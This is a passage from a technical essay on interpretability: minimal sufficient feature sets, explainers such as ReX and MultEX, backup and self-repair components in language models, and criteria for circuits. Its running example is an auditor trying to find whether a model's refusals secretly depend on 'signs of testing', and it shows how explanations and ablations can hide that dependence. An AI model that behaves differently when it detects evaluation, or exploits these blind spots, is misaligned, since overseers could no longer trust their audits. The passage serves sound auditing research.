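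Their proposition about masking the whole collection is still correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion. If masking the collection changes the output, the collection must contain at least one complete actual cause, meaning a group of features that flips the output when changed, though changing only part of the group would not. Here the collection contains the actual cause {1, 2}, but only one feature from each of the other two, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Similarly, the method guarantees that the leftover features contain no further sufficient set, but other sufficient sets can combine leftover features with ones the method has already used.

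Carter and colleagues chose sets that do not overlap to keep the search manageable and the number of sets small enough to interpret. That works well when the alternatives have no features in common, as with "A or D". It could mislead an auditor if a model refuses whenever it finds two of three warning signs: harmful wording, a suspicious attachment and signs of testing. For a request with all three, SIS might report only the wording and the attachment. The auditor would not learn that when a request has harmful wording but no suspicious attachment, the model refuses only if the request looks like a test.

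### How an explainer can hide the same feature every time

Most explainers don't choose at random among the minimal sufficient sets. If they did, an auditor who ran one on many requests would eventually see D. In the running example, greedy deletion drops whichever of A and D it tries first. If it always tries D first, it returns {A} for every request that has both. An auditor who explains a thousand such requests gets {A} every time, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because every result depends on the same arbitrary choice to try D first.

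The same thing can happen with protected attributes. If a lender's program always tries to delete these first, it will keep one only when every sufficient set contains at least one. A protected attribute will then appear in an explanation only if the decision itself is biased, and applicants whose decisions have sufficient explanations without protected attributes will never see that the classifier is biased.

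An auditor who tries D last instead won't always find it. Suppose the model refuses if A is present or if D and E are both present, and the request has all three. The program returns {D, E} if it tries A, then E, then D, but it returns {A} if it tries E, then A, then D. So whether the program finds D also depends on the order of the other features, and the number of possible orders grows even faster than the number of sets.

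Preferring the smallest set would also hide D here, because {A} is smaller than {D, E}. This preference is reasonable. Fernandes and Rocha (2026), in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt*, guarantee a smallest set for linear classifiers that can decline to decide, and argue that people find short explanations easier to inspect, communicate and act on. But a smallest-set rule leaves out some kinds of features more often than others. A single word can make a request look harmful, whereas signs of testing are often spread over many words. The smallest set would then tend to contain the harmful word, even if the signs of testing were also sufficient.

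### Describing all the sets at once

Darwiche and Hirth combine all the minimal sufficient sets into one statement, which they call the complete reason. In one of their examples, a college admits Greg, who passed the entrance exam, has applied before and has work experience, but does not have high grades. The decision has two minimal sufficient sets: the exam with the earlier application, and the exam with the work experience. The complete reason for his admission is that he passed the exam and had either applied before or worked. This implies that he passed the exam, so the exam is necessary. For the auditor's request, the complete reason is "A or D", so it would show D's role immediately.

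A complete reason can be short even when there are far too many sets to list. For the 101 voters, the complete reason is that at least 51 voted yes. According to *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), a program can compute the complete reason in time proportional to the size of the classifier, if the classifier is in a suitable form. Getting it into that form is the hard part. Researchers have converted some Bayesian networks and some types of neural network into logical circuits that make the same decisions, but these models are far smaller than a large language model.

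Even with the complete reason, checking whether a feature is relevant can be hard, because a feature can appear in a formula without affecting it. For example, "A, or both A and D" means the same as "A", so D has no effect. The complete reason behaves like a monotonic classifier whose inputs record which features keep their actual values, and checking relevance is NP-hard for monotonic classifiers. Checking necessity remains easy.

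Another option is to list the sets one by one. This works if there are only a few, but an auditor can conclude little from a partial list. In the vote with 11 people, 210 of the 462 minimal sets leave out any given voter, so an auditor could read 210 explanations before that voter appeared. Chockler and colleagues prove that, in general, finding a second explanation of an image is no easier than finding the first. An auditor interested in a particular feature would do better to search for sets that contain it.

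### Scoring features by responsibility

An explainer can avoid choosing among the sets by giving each feature a score that takes all of them into account. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed one such score, the degree of responsibility, in 2004. When features affect the output directly and independently of one another, a feature's degree of responsibility is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest actual cause that contains it. If no actual cause contains it, the degree is 0.

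If each of m inputs is enough by itself, the output changes only when all m change, so each has a degree of 1/m. In the running example, A and D each have a degree of 1/2. Under the strict rule, the features that belong to actual causes are exactly the relevant ones, so every relevant feature gets a score above zero. D therefore gets a score even if the explainer chooses {A}.

A feature that is sufficient by itself can still have a low degree. If D is one of ten warning signs that are each enough for a refusal, its degree is 0.1, and an auditor who looks only at the highest degrees may overlook it. On a request with D and none of the other nine, its degree is 1. A low degree shows that many other features would also have to change to change the output on this input, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on the feature on other inputs. Computing exact degrees is also intractable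 for large inputs.

ReX, a tool that Chockler and colleagues described in a journal article in June 2026, ranks the pixels of an image by a related score, sufficient responsibility. This is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains the pixel. The two scores can rank the same situations in opposite ways:

| When all the features are present | Degree of responsibility of each | Sufficient responsibility of each |
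|---|---|---|
| Any one of m features is enough | 1/m | 1 |
| All m features are needed | 1 | 1/m |
| Any two of three features are enough | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Sufficient responsibility suits an auditor worried about backup features, because a feature that is sufficient by itself gets the top score no matter how many others are also sufficient. But the pseudocode for ReX is closer to the ordinary degree of responsibility. It gives a part of an image a score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other parts one has to mask before masking this part changes the label.

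### How ReX ranks pixels

ReX can't test every set of pixels, so it works with larger blocks:

- It divides the image at random into four rectangles, runs the classifier with different combinations of them masked, and scores each rectangle.
- It divides the rectangles that matter into four again and repeats the process. If the classifier needs two rectangles together, ReX leaves one visible while it divides the other. It stops when the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all have the same score.
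- It does all this from 20 random starting divisions by default and averages the scores into a map.
- It adds pixels to a blank image, starting with the highest scores, until the classifier gives the original label.

The resulting set of pixels is sufficient when the rest of the image is masked, but it may not be minimal. Chockler and colleagues compared its size with the sizes of sets they built by adding pixels in the order other tools ranked them. The table gives the average share of an ImageNet photo that each tool's sets covered, for three image classifiers.

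| Ranking tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 16.9% | 2.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 62.8% | 3.4% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 22.5% | 4.9% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 54.8% | 43.6% |

ReX took about six seconds per image. In another test, the researchers covered part of each photo with a black patch that didn't change the label. For ResNet50, 97% of the average ReX explanation lay outside the patch. These results show that ReX is good at finding small sufficient sets, but they don't measure how many other sets it misses. By default, ReX further examines only the smallest successful combination at each stage, so its preference for small sets also affects the map. Random starting divisions reduce this effect.

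The map can nevertheless reveal alternatives. For a photo of a starfish, it has four separate peaks, and each leads to a different sufficient set. This photo did badly on a common test called the deletion curve, which removes pixels from the highest-ranked down and treats a fast fall in the classifier's confidence as a sign of a good ranking. Its deletion score was 0.32, compared with 0.1 for a photo of a bison whose map has only one peak (lower is supposed to be better). Chockler and colleagues argue that confidence fell slowly because the classifier could still recognize the starfish from the parts that remained, not because the ranking was bad. An auditor can treat a bad deletion score, like the bad comprehensiveness score of {A}, as a possible sign that other features were also enough.

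### Finding several explanations of one image

The same group built a second tool, MultEX, to extract several explanations from the map. It places a circle at a random point on the image and masks everything outside it. If the classifier doesn't give the original label, MultEX enlarges the circle, and if that fails, it moves the circle towards pixels with higher scores. When the label matches, it removes unneeded pixels. After many searches, it keeps a group of explanations that overlap no more than the user allows.

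Chockler and colleagues tested MultEX with ResNet50 on 3,923 ImageNet photos, allowing no overlap between explanations. They ran it once with no minimum confidence and once requiring each explanation to give at least 90% of the classifier's confidence in the full photo.

| Separate explanations found | No minimum confidence | At least 90% of original confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% of photos | 52% |
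| 2 | 18% | 31% |
| 3 | 27% | 12% |
| 4 or more | 47% | 4% |

So a tool that returns one explanation leaves out at least one entirely separate alternative for 92% of these photos, or for 48% under the stricter requirement. The true number of sufficient sets is probably much higher, because the ban on overlap excludes most of them. For the two-out-of-three classifier, the ban would leave only one of the three sets. The numbers also depend on the network. The researchers found fewer explanations per photo for ViT, whose sufficient sets are larger.

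ResNet50 labels a picture of a tennis player "racket", and MultEX found three small regions that were each enough for that label. Two of them include part of the racket. The third is a piece of the player's shorts, and the classifier's confidence in the label was slightly higher with that region (0.25) than with either of the others (about 0.23). A developer who saw only one of the racket regions would have had no reason to suspect a fault.

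## Backup components and self-repair in language models

In the switching network described earlier, the signal for signs of testing (D) takes over only if the signal for apparent harm (A) is missing. Researchers found something similar in a real language model in 2022: when they removed the parts that seemed to produce its answer, other parts produced it instead. Removing a component to test whether the model relies on it can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion. Researchers still disagree about whether these other parts are true backups, which do nothing until something fails, or were already active in the intact model.

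### How GPT-2 small completes a name

Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer reads the residual stream and adds its output to it. Attention heads add information from earlier positions in the text, while MLP layers, which consist of neurons, work on one position at a time. At the end, the model rescales the residual stream and converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Because the components' contributions are summed, researchers can estimate each component's direct effect, which is how much it directly raised the score of a given token.

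GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how it completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and they measured the margin, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". They found a circuit of 26 heads that works in three main steps:

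- Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
- Other heads steer attention away from "John".
- Three heads, called name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two more heads lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this stops the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

To check that they had not missed any name movers, they removed all three at once by replacing each head's output with its average over similar sentences about three unrelated people, which keeps the grammar but removes the answer. The margin fell by only 5%. When they measured direct effects again, other heads were now writing "Mary". They chose the eight with the largest effects and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of these heads already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names, and two copied "John".

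In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with their own sentences. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

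### Backups as a case of preemption

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that these backups are an example of preemption. The name movers are like Suzy's early rock, and the backup heads are like Billy's late one. A researcher who removes one component at a time will not find the backups, because removing a backup changes little while the name movers are working.

The same method can miss components that act at the same time. Suppose either of two neurons can drive a third close to its maximum. If both are active, removing either one barely changes the third, so neither seems to matter. The symmetric network works this way.

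Mueller expects preemption to be easier to detect than overdetermination, because a researcher can remove the components already found and look for new ones. He also says ordinary ablation would find the first component, but this is true only if the backup is imperfect, since a perfect backup would leave the output unchanged. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by first changing only what each head sent directly to the output, so the change could not affect later heads.

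Mueller argues that some kinds of feature may be stored redundantly more often than others, so a search that misses some components could systematically hide those kinds. This is a reason not to accept such gaps, even when there are too many combinations to test. An auditor has no reason to rule out that features that represent signs of testing are among those hidden.

Mueller recommends testing a component both by removing it when it is active and by activating it when it is inactive to see whether the behavior appears. In the running example, adding either A or D to a request with neither produces a refusal, so the second test finds both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a related result for circuits made of logical gates. Tests that disrupt a working run can recover every input to an "and" gate but not every input to an "or" gate. The reverse holds for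 tests that restore parts of a disrupted run.

### Evidence of components that are redundant at the same time

Mueller noted in 2024 that researchers had found preemption in large language models but had not shown simultaneous overdetermination. When several components push towards the same output, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

The philosophical paper *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls overdetermination "a ubiquitous feature of neural networks". But it uses the word to mean redundancy, which also includes backups, so it does not answer Mueller's question.

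*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies a language model with logical operations built into its layers. Some units distinguish function words, such as "the", from content words, such as "house". Removing one such unit changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat, a unit of information, but removing a whole block of units did more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The paper concludes that training had spread each feature across many units, and that researchers should remove the feature from all of them at once. This looks like simultaneous overdetermination, although the model has an unusual design.

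The evidence from GPT-2 in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) is weaker. The paper identifies features that each respond to a particular name. Removing 15 of them lowered the average margin only from 3.71 to 3.33, which the paper attributes to redundant pathways. However, removing a single feature lowered the margin by an average of 0.67 on sentences where its name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other sentences. The overall drop may be small partly because many test sentences were about other people.

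### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Hydra Effect* that compensation also occurs in a larger model and when the task is to recall facts. They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They compared each layer's direct effect on the score of the model's preferred answer with how far that score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

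For most prompts and layers, removing a layer lowered the score of the preferred answer by less than the layer's direct effect. One would expect a drop at least as large as the direct effect, because the removal could also disrupt later layers that depend on the removed one. After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Some MLP layers that normally lower the preferred answer's score also lowered it less after the removal. At the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

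A simple model shows how each change can hide the effect of a removal. Let u be the input, let x be a component that normally copies it, so that x = u, and let the output be

y = x + f(x, u).

McGrath and colleagues consider two versions of f, the part that responds to x:

- Erasure: f = −x. The output is always 0, whether x is working or not.
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise. The output is always u, because f supplies the signal when x does not.

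Removing x changes nothing in either case, although x has a direct effect of u in the intact model.

They ask whether we should hold the original layer responsible for the output, or the parts that compensate when it is gone, and suggest that Halpern's theory of actual causation could help. Under his 2015 definition, x is an actual cause of the output being 1 in the self-repair version with u = 1. On the intact run, x is 1, f is 0 and the output is 1. If we set x to 0 and hold f at 0, the output falls to 0. The backup f is not an actual cause, because it added nothing to the output.

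It is still unclear why models have backups. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so trains the network to work without them. But the model in the Hydra study was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would have a similar effect.

### Repair without a backup

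In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the direct effect lost when a head is removed minus the resulting drop in the correct token's score. For example, if removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

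They found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the attention head. They concluded that no single mechanism was likely to explain all the self-repair, and identified two that contribute.

One source of self-repair is the final rescaling, in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. Suppose the correct token has a score of 10 and the removed head contributed 0.5 of it. If rescaling makes the remaining 9.5 count for 2% more, the new score is 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5, although no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a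 head's direct effect on average, but warn against treating this figure as precise.

The second mechanism is the loss of a later component's opposing output. Suppose an early component adds x to a score, which causes a later one to subtract 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. If we remove the early component, the later one stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3x. The other 0.7x counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found neurons that behave like this. A few of them often did much of the repair, but which ones did so varied by prompt. For one head, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

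Neither mechanism requires a component reserved for failures, but Rushing and Nanda think something like preemption may happen with names. On ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names even when nothing has been removed. They also start copying names when they receive the input that the name movers normally get. Rushing and Nanda speculate that both groups respond to a signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers, which come earlier, remove this signal after copying the name. They also note that some other kinds of head do not seem to have backups.

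### Searching for dormant backups

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues introduced, looks for components that become important only after others are gone. The researcher first chooses a primary set, such as the three name movers. The score for any other component u is then

score(u) = effect of removing u after the primary set − effect of removing u from the intact model.

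The effect is the size of the change in the scores of all possible next tokens, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model gave a high probability, so the method does not require a known right answer. A component that is equally important in both conditions scores 0, and a backup has a positive score.

Gong and colleagues also prove that some measurements of the intact model cannot detect a perfectly dormant backup. For example, let the output be p + b + n, where p is a primary component with the value 1. The backup b is 0 while p is 1 and becomes 1 if p is removed, while n is always 0. In the intact model, b and n are both 0, so their values don't show which one is the backup.

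| | Backup b | Idle part n |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Change in output per unit of change in the component | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of removing it from the intact model | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing it after p | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows are identical, so any score that uses only these measurements must be the same for b and n. The proof covers only measurements of one component at a time, so it does not rule out finding the backup in other ways, such as by studying the network's weights.

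A second result explains why two measurements per component are enough. The three name movers could affect a backup individually, in pairs or all together, which makes seven possible interactions. Gong and colleagues prove that these interactions sum exactly to the change in a component's effect after removing the whole primary set, so there is no need to measure each one.

This makes the search much cheaper than testing every combination:

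| Test on GPT-2 small's 144 heads | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Remove each head alone | 144 |
| Remove every pair | 10,296 |
| Remove every group of three | 487,344 |
| Remove every possible group | about 2 × 10⁴³ |
| Conditional co-ablation for one primary set | 284 |

The last figure counts two runs for each of the other 141 heads, one run of the intact model, and one without the name movers, with each run covering many sentences. The saving depends on already knowing which primary set to remove. An auditor who had to try every group of three heads as the primary set would again need a large number of runs.

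On the name task, the method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance and 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. To check whether damage alone explained the result, Gong and colleagues removed 16 other groups of three heads that affected the output about as much as the name movers did. The figure then fell to about 40%.

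They also tested whether the top eight heads carried out the repair. After the name movers were removed, holding these heads at their original outputs eliminated 0.90 of the margin, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. They then measured a circuit's incompleteness, the gap between how the circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers. Adding the top eight heads to a circuit that lacked backups lowered its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. A simpler method, which ranks heads only by their effect after the removal, lowered it further, to 0.18. However, removing the heads chosen by the simpler method affected the model less like removing the known backups than removing the top eight did, so a circuit can respond like the full model without containing the same backup heads.

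The evidence beyond this task is positive but weaker. Gong and colleagues compared the scores with direct measurements of repair in twelve cases covering four kinds of head. The two rankings agreed more than chance would predict in eleven cases, but the average rank agreement was only 0.123 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Counterweights that were already active

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose a rival explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the part that seems to compensate, which they call a counterweight, was already opposing the signal in the intact model. Removing the signal also removes this opposition, as with the neurons that subtract 0.7x.

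Removing a signal completely gives only one new measurement, which is not enough to tell whether another part switched on or had been responding in proportion to the signal all along. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal's strength. They asked four models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs, one true and one false, that differed in one detail. In each model, they found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right answer.

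They set the core's signal to different strengths, written λ. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value for the opposite statement, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between them. At each strength, they measured how much a later part r of the network supported the right verdict. They found that this contribution roughly follows a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Here own_r is the part's contribution when λ = 0, and γ_r is the slope. If γ_r is negative, the part supports the right verdict less as the core's signal gets stronger, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ_r is positive, they call it a relay, because it passes on the core's signal.

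For true statements, one neuron in Gemma has an own_r of about −0.33 and a slope of about −0.73, so it contributes −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core is neutral and +0.40 when the core's signal is reversed. Researchers who only neutralized the core would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.73 and might call that self-repair, even though the neuron would still push against the right answer, just less strongly.

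Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions, meaning single neurons or similar units that write a fixed pattern to the residual stream. For 68 of them, the slope was reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers did not use λ = ½ or λ = −½ to fit the lines, but the lines still explained 65–91% of the variation in contributions at those values, depending on the model.

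These results have several limits:

- They come from one kind of question, and the researchers chose directions that promote or suppress words related to truth. Other directions might have a different mix of counterweights and relays.
- A slightly curved line predicts the intermediate strengths better than a straight one, and the pattern breaks down when the signal goes beyond full reversal. The evidence supports a smooth response more than an exact linear law.
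- Each point is an average over roughly 500 pairs of statements. If a part switched on at a different strength for each pair, the average could still look smooth.

Ahmad and colleagues also tested the name circuit in GPT-2 small by varying the signal in two of the name movers. Seven of the ten later heads fit the pattern, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head already known to suppress the predicted name, and the next steepest was −0.13. They conclude that the reported backups were "the release of a coupling already active in the clean model".

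That conclusion may go too far, because a negative slope doesn't show that a part opposes the answer in the intact model. For example, a dormant backup with own_r = 1 and γ_r = −1 follows the linear law exactly, contributing nothing when λ = 1 and 1 when λ = 0. Whether a part is active in the intact model depends on own_r + γ_r, not on the slope alone. The Gemma neuron clearly does oppose the answer. But Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup name movers together added 0.57 to the margin before any removal. As a group, they seem to be weak helpers that contribute more when the name movers are gone, rather than dormant backups or parts that oppose the answer.

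### What each account means for an auditor

The table compares a dormant backup with a counterweight that cancels 70% of the primary signal.

| | Dormant backup | Counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Intact output | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 |
| Output without the primary | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Output without the second part | 1 | 1 |
| Self-repair, as Rushing and Nanda measure it | 1 | 0.7 |

When one part of a model is removed, a second part may compensate because it is a backup or because it is a counterweight that had been lowering the output. Self-repair is large in both cases, but the behavior survives only if the second part is a backup. Removing the second part from the intact model also distinguishes the cases, because the output rises only if that part is a counterweight.

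A dormant backup is not an actual cause of the output in the intact run, for the same reason Billy's late throw did not break the bottle. A counterweight is a cause of the output in that run being 0.3 instead of 1, although it does not help produce the behavior it opposes.

An auditor might remove the signal for apparent harm and find that the model still refuses a test request. If signs of testing control a dormant backup, they did not cause the original refusal, but they can cause other refusals that will disappear after release. If the only compensation comes from a component that normally counteracts the harm signal, there is no backup route to refusal, and the refusal must have another source that was active all along. An auditor who measures only how much self-repair occurred cannot tell which case applies.

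In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence that opposition is common in intact models. In five of the seven model families they studied, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. When they strengthened one layer's contribution, the next layer's opposition increased nearly linearly. When they removed the contribution, some layers began to push in its original direction, which looks like self-repair.

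This supports the idea that compensation can come from a response that is always present. The pattern doesn't explain the backup name movers, though, because GPT-2 is one of the two model families without it. The pattern also mostly involves neighboring layers, while the counterweight in Gemma is ten layers after one of the core neurons it responds to.

Both kinds of compensation can occur in the same model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured them separately on the name task in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. When they removed ten important heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, other parts made up for 0.97 of the lost margin. Of this, 0.32 came from heads that suppressed the answer less than before. Another 0.51 came from a net rise in the contributions of the remaining heads and MLP layers, and the rest came from rescaling. The 0.51 includes parts that were already helping,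 so it doesn't show how many had been dormant.

They also found less repair in larger models from the Pythia family, which all trained on the same text:

| | 410 million parameters | 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression of the answer in the intact model, as a share of the margin | 25% | 5% |
| Change in the margin after heads with a combined direct effect of 0.5 are removed | +0.05 | −0.38 |
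| Share of the loss remaining after reduced suppression that other heads make up for | about 80% | about 9% |

The last row comes from a separate test with a direct effect of about 0.8. If the trend continues, removing a component from a large model may measure its importance more accurately than the early work on GPT-2 suggested. But the results cover only one task and models much smaller than today's leading ones. The figures are also net totals, so a strong backup can go unnoticed if other heads respond in the opposite direction. Gupta and colleagues found that some backup responses still protected the answer at every size they tested.

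## Circuits as minimal sufficient sets of components

In the symmetric network described earlier, one internal signal (H_A) responds to apparent harm and another (H_D) responds to signs of testing. On a request with both features, the network still refuses if we ablate either signal and keep the other. So {H_A} and {H_D} are minimal sufficient sets of components, just as {A} and {D} are minimal sufficient sets of features. Researchers who look for circuits usually want a small set of components that reproduces a behavior when they ablate everything else. They can run into the same problem as the auditor, because a circuit can fully reproduce the refusal and still omit H_D.

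### The same search, one level down

ACDC, a widely used program for finding circuits, resembles greedy deletion. It treats the network as components joined by edges, each carrying one component's output to another. Working backwards from the network's output, it replaces the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from a corrupted version of the input. If the model's predictions stay close enough to the originals, ACDC permanently removes the edge. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026), most methods score every edge and keep the smallest group of top-ranked edges that recovers a target share of the model's performance, generally at least 80%.

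Unlike a sufficient set of features, a circuit usually has to work on a whole dataset. If every request in the dataset has both features, {H_A} passes. If some requests look like tests but don't look harmful, {H_A} fails on those, and the circuit has to include H_D. Whether an auditor sees H_D can therefore depend on which examples are in the dataset.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

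Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria to judge their circuit for completing names in GPT-2 small. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average margin between the right name and the wrong one when everything outside C is ablated.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small for every set K of components in C.
- Minimality: for every component v in C, there is a set K of other components in C such that |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large.

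Faithfulness is a form of sufficiency. Completeness requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike after the same parts are removed from both. The table applies these ideas to the symmetric network and a request with both features, counting a refusal as 1 and an answer as 0.

| Circuit | Faithfulness gap | Largest completeness gap | Still refuses after losing one component? |
|---|---|---|---|
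| {H_A} | 0 | 1, when K = {H_A} | no |
| {H_A, H_D} | 0 | 0 | yes |

If we remove H_A from both the first circuit and the full model, the circuit has nothing left, but the model still has H_D and refuses. So the first circuit is incomplete even though it is a minimal sufficient set, and adding H_D to complete it would make it no longer minimal.

Wang and colleagues avoid this conflict by using a weaker kind of minimality. Their test lets us remove H_D first. Removing H_A then ends the refusal, so H_A belongs in the circuit. The 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition similarly lets us suppose that Billy did not throw. But the circuit test lacks the restriction that rules out Billy's late throw, so a dormant backup also passes. The criteria give the same results for the switching network, where H_D was off. An auditor using them would find H_D in both networks but could not tell from them whether it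 contributed to this refusal.

The name circuit recovered 87% of the full model's margin of 3.56. Checking completeness for every subset of its 26 heads would take about 67 million comparisons, so Wang and colleagues tested only some subsets. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps between the circuit and the full model. But when the researchers built subsets step by step to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's original margin. These subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no clear interpretation.

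They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the heads that lower the answer's score. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the fuller circuit, but removing components at random easily showed that it was incomplete. A researcher who chose between the two by faithfulness would have picked the simpler one.

A check that takes less compute is to run the complement, meaning everything outside the circuit, and see whether it can do the task. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes this as standard practice. It is the completeness test for the single case K = C, and it would show that {H_A} is incomplete, much as the comprehensiveness score did for {A}.

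### Circuits with proofs

These tests use sample inputs and one kind of ablation. Hadad and colleagues replaced the samples with two guarantees over continuous ranges, in work from February 2026:

- Input guarantee: for every input in a region around the sample images, the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's output. The components outside the circuit stay at a fixed value, such as zero.
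- Replacement guarantee: for each sample image, the circuit's output stays within the tolerance whatever values the other components take, as long as some input in the region could produce those values.

To prove the first guarantee, they join a copy of the circuit to the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. For the second, they feed the full network a different input and use its activity to fill in the parts that the circuit lacks.

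The table compares greedy searches that test sample images with greedy searches that require a proof of the input guarantee. The components are neurons for the digits. For the other datasets, they are filters, each of which detects a pattern across an image.

| Images | Components, sampled search | Sampled circuits that hold across the region | Components, proved search | Time, proved search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
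| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sampled searches took less than a second, but most of their circuits failed somewhere in the region. Adding one to three components on average fixed these circuits. When the region was five times as wide, the proved circuits for the digit network grew to an average of 28.8 neurons, most of the network. The networks had at most 72 components, so the method is still far from being usable on a language model.

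The replacement guarantee has the same limitation as proofs about input features. In the experiments, it covers only a small region around each image. H_D would stay on throughout a similar region around a test request. In one run, the search returned an empty circuit because nothing in the region changed the output enough to matter.

### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of minimal circuit, which they illustrate with a toy network. The network has six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. Component 1 outputs x₂, components 2 and 3 each output x₁, components 4 and 5 each output 1 only when exactly one input is 1, and component 6 always outputs 0. The network's answer is 1 if an odd number of components output 1, and 0 otherwise. Components 2 and 3 cancel out, as do 4 and 5, so the answer always equals x₂.

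| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing some single component breaks the circuit | all six components |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | {1, 2, 3} |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | {2, 4} |
| Cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit has fewer components | {1} |

For sufficient sets of features, "minimal" means subset-minimal. Greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal set in one pass if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful set never makes it unfaithful. For circuits, faithfulness is not always monotonic.

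Hadad and colleagues prove that faithfulness is monotonic if a circuit must meet both guarantees at once and two conditions hold. The region that supplies the replacement values must contain the region of inputs being tested, and any mixture of allowed replacement values must itself be allowed. A component added to a circuit takes its real value instead of a replacement. Under these conditions, that real value was already an allowed replacement, so the proof for the smaller circuit also covers the larger one.

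The second condition is hard to meet. Two neurons that copy the same input always have the same value, so no real input produces a mixture in which their values differ.

With monotonicity, the relationship between minimal sufficient sets and minimal change sets also holds for circuits. A blocking set is a group of components that breaks faithfulness when removed from the full network, and the smallest circuits are the smallest sets that share a component with every blocking set. Hadad and colleagues listed blocking sets of up to three neurons for 50 images of digits, which gave a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. Some of the greedy circuits matched this limit, which proves they were as small as possible.

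A circuit can be minimal under any of the four grades without being unique. The toy network has five subset-minimal circuits: {1}, {2, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 4} and {3, 5}. In the symmetric network, even the smallest circuit is not unique, because {H_A} and {H_D} are the same size.

If faithfulness is monotonic, an auditor can check for other minimal circuits in the same way as checking whether a feature is necessary, by removing each of the circuit's components from the full network, one at a time. If every removal breaks faithfulness, the circuit is the only minimal one. Hadad and colleagues use such removals to bound the size of circuits, not to count them.

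### Counting the circuits in small networks

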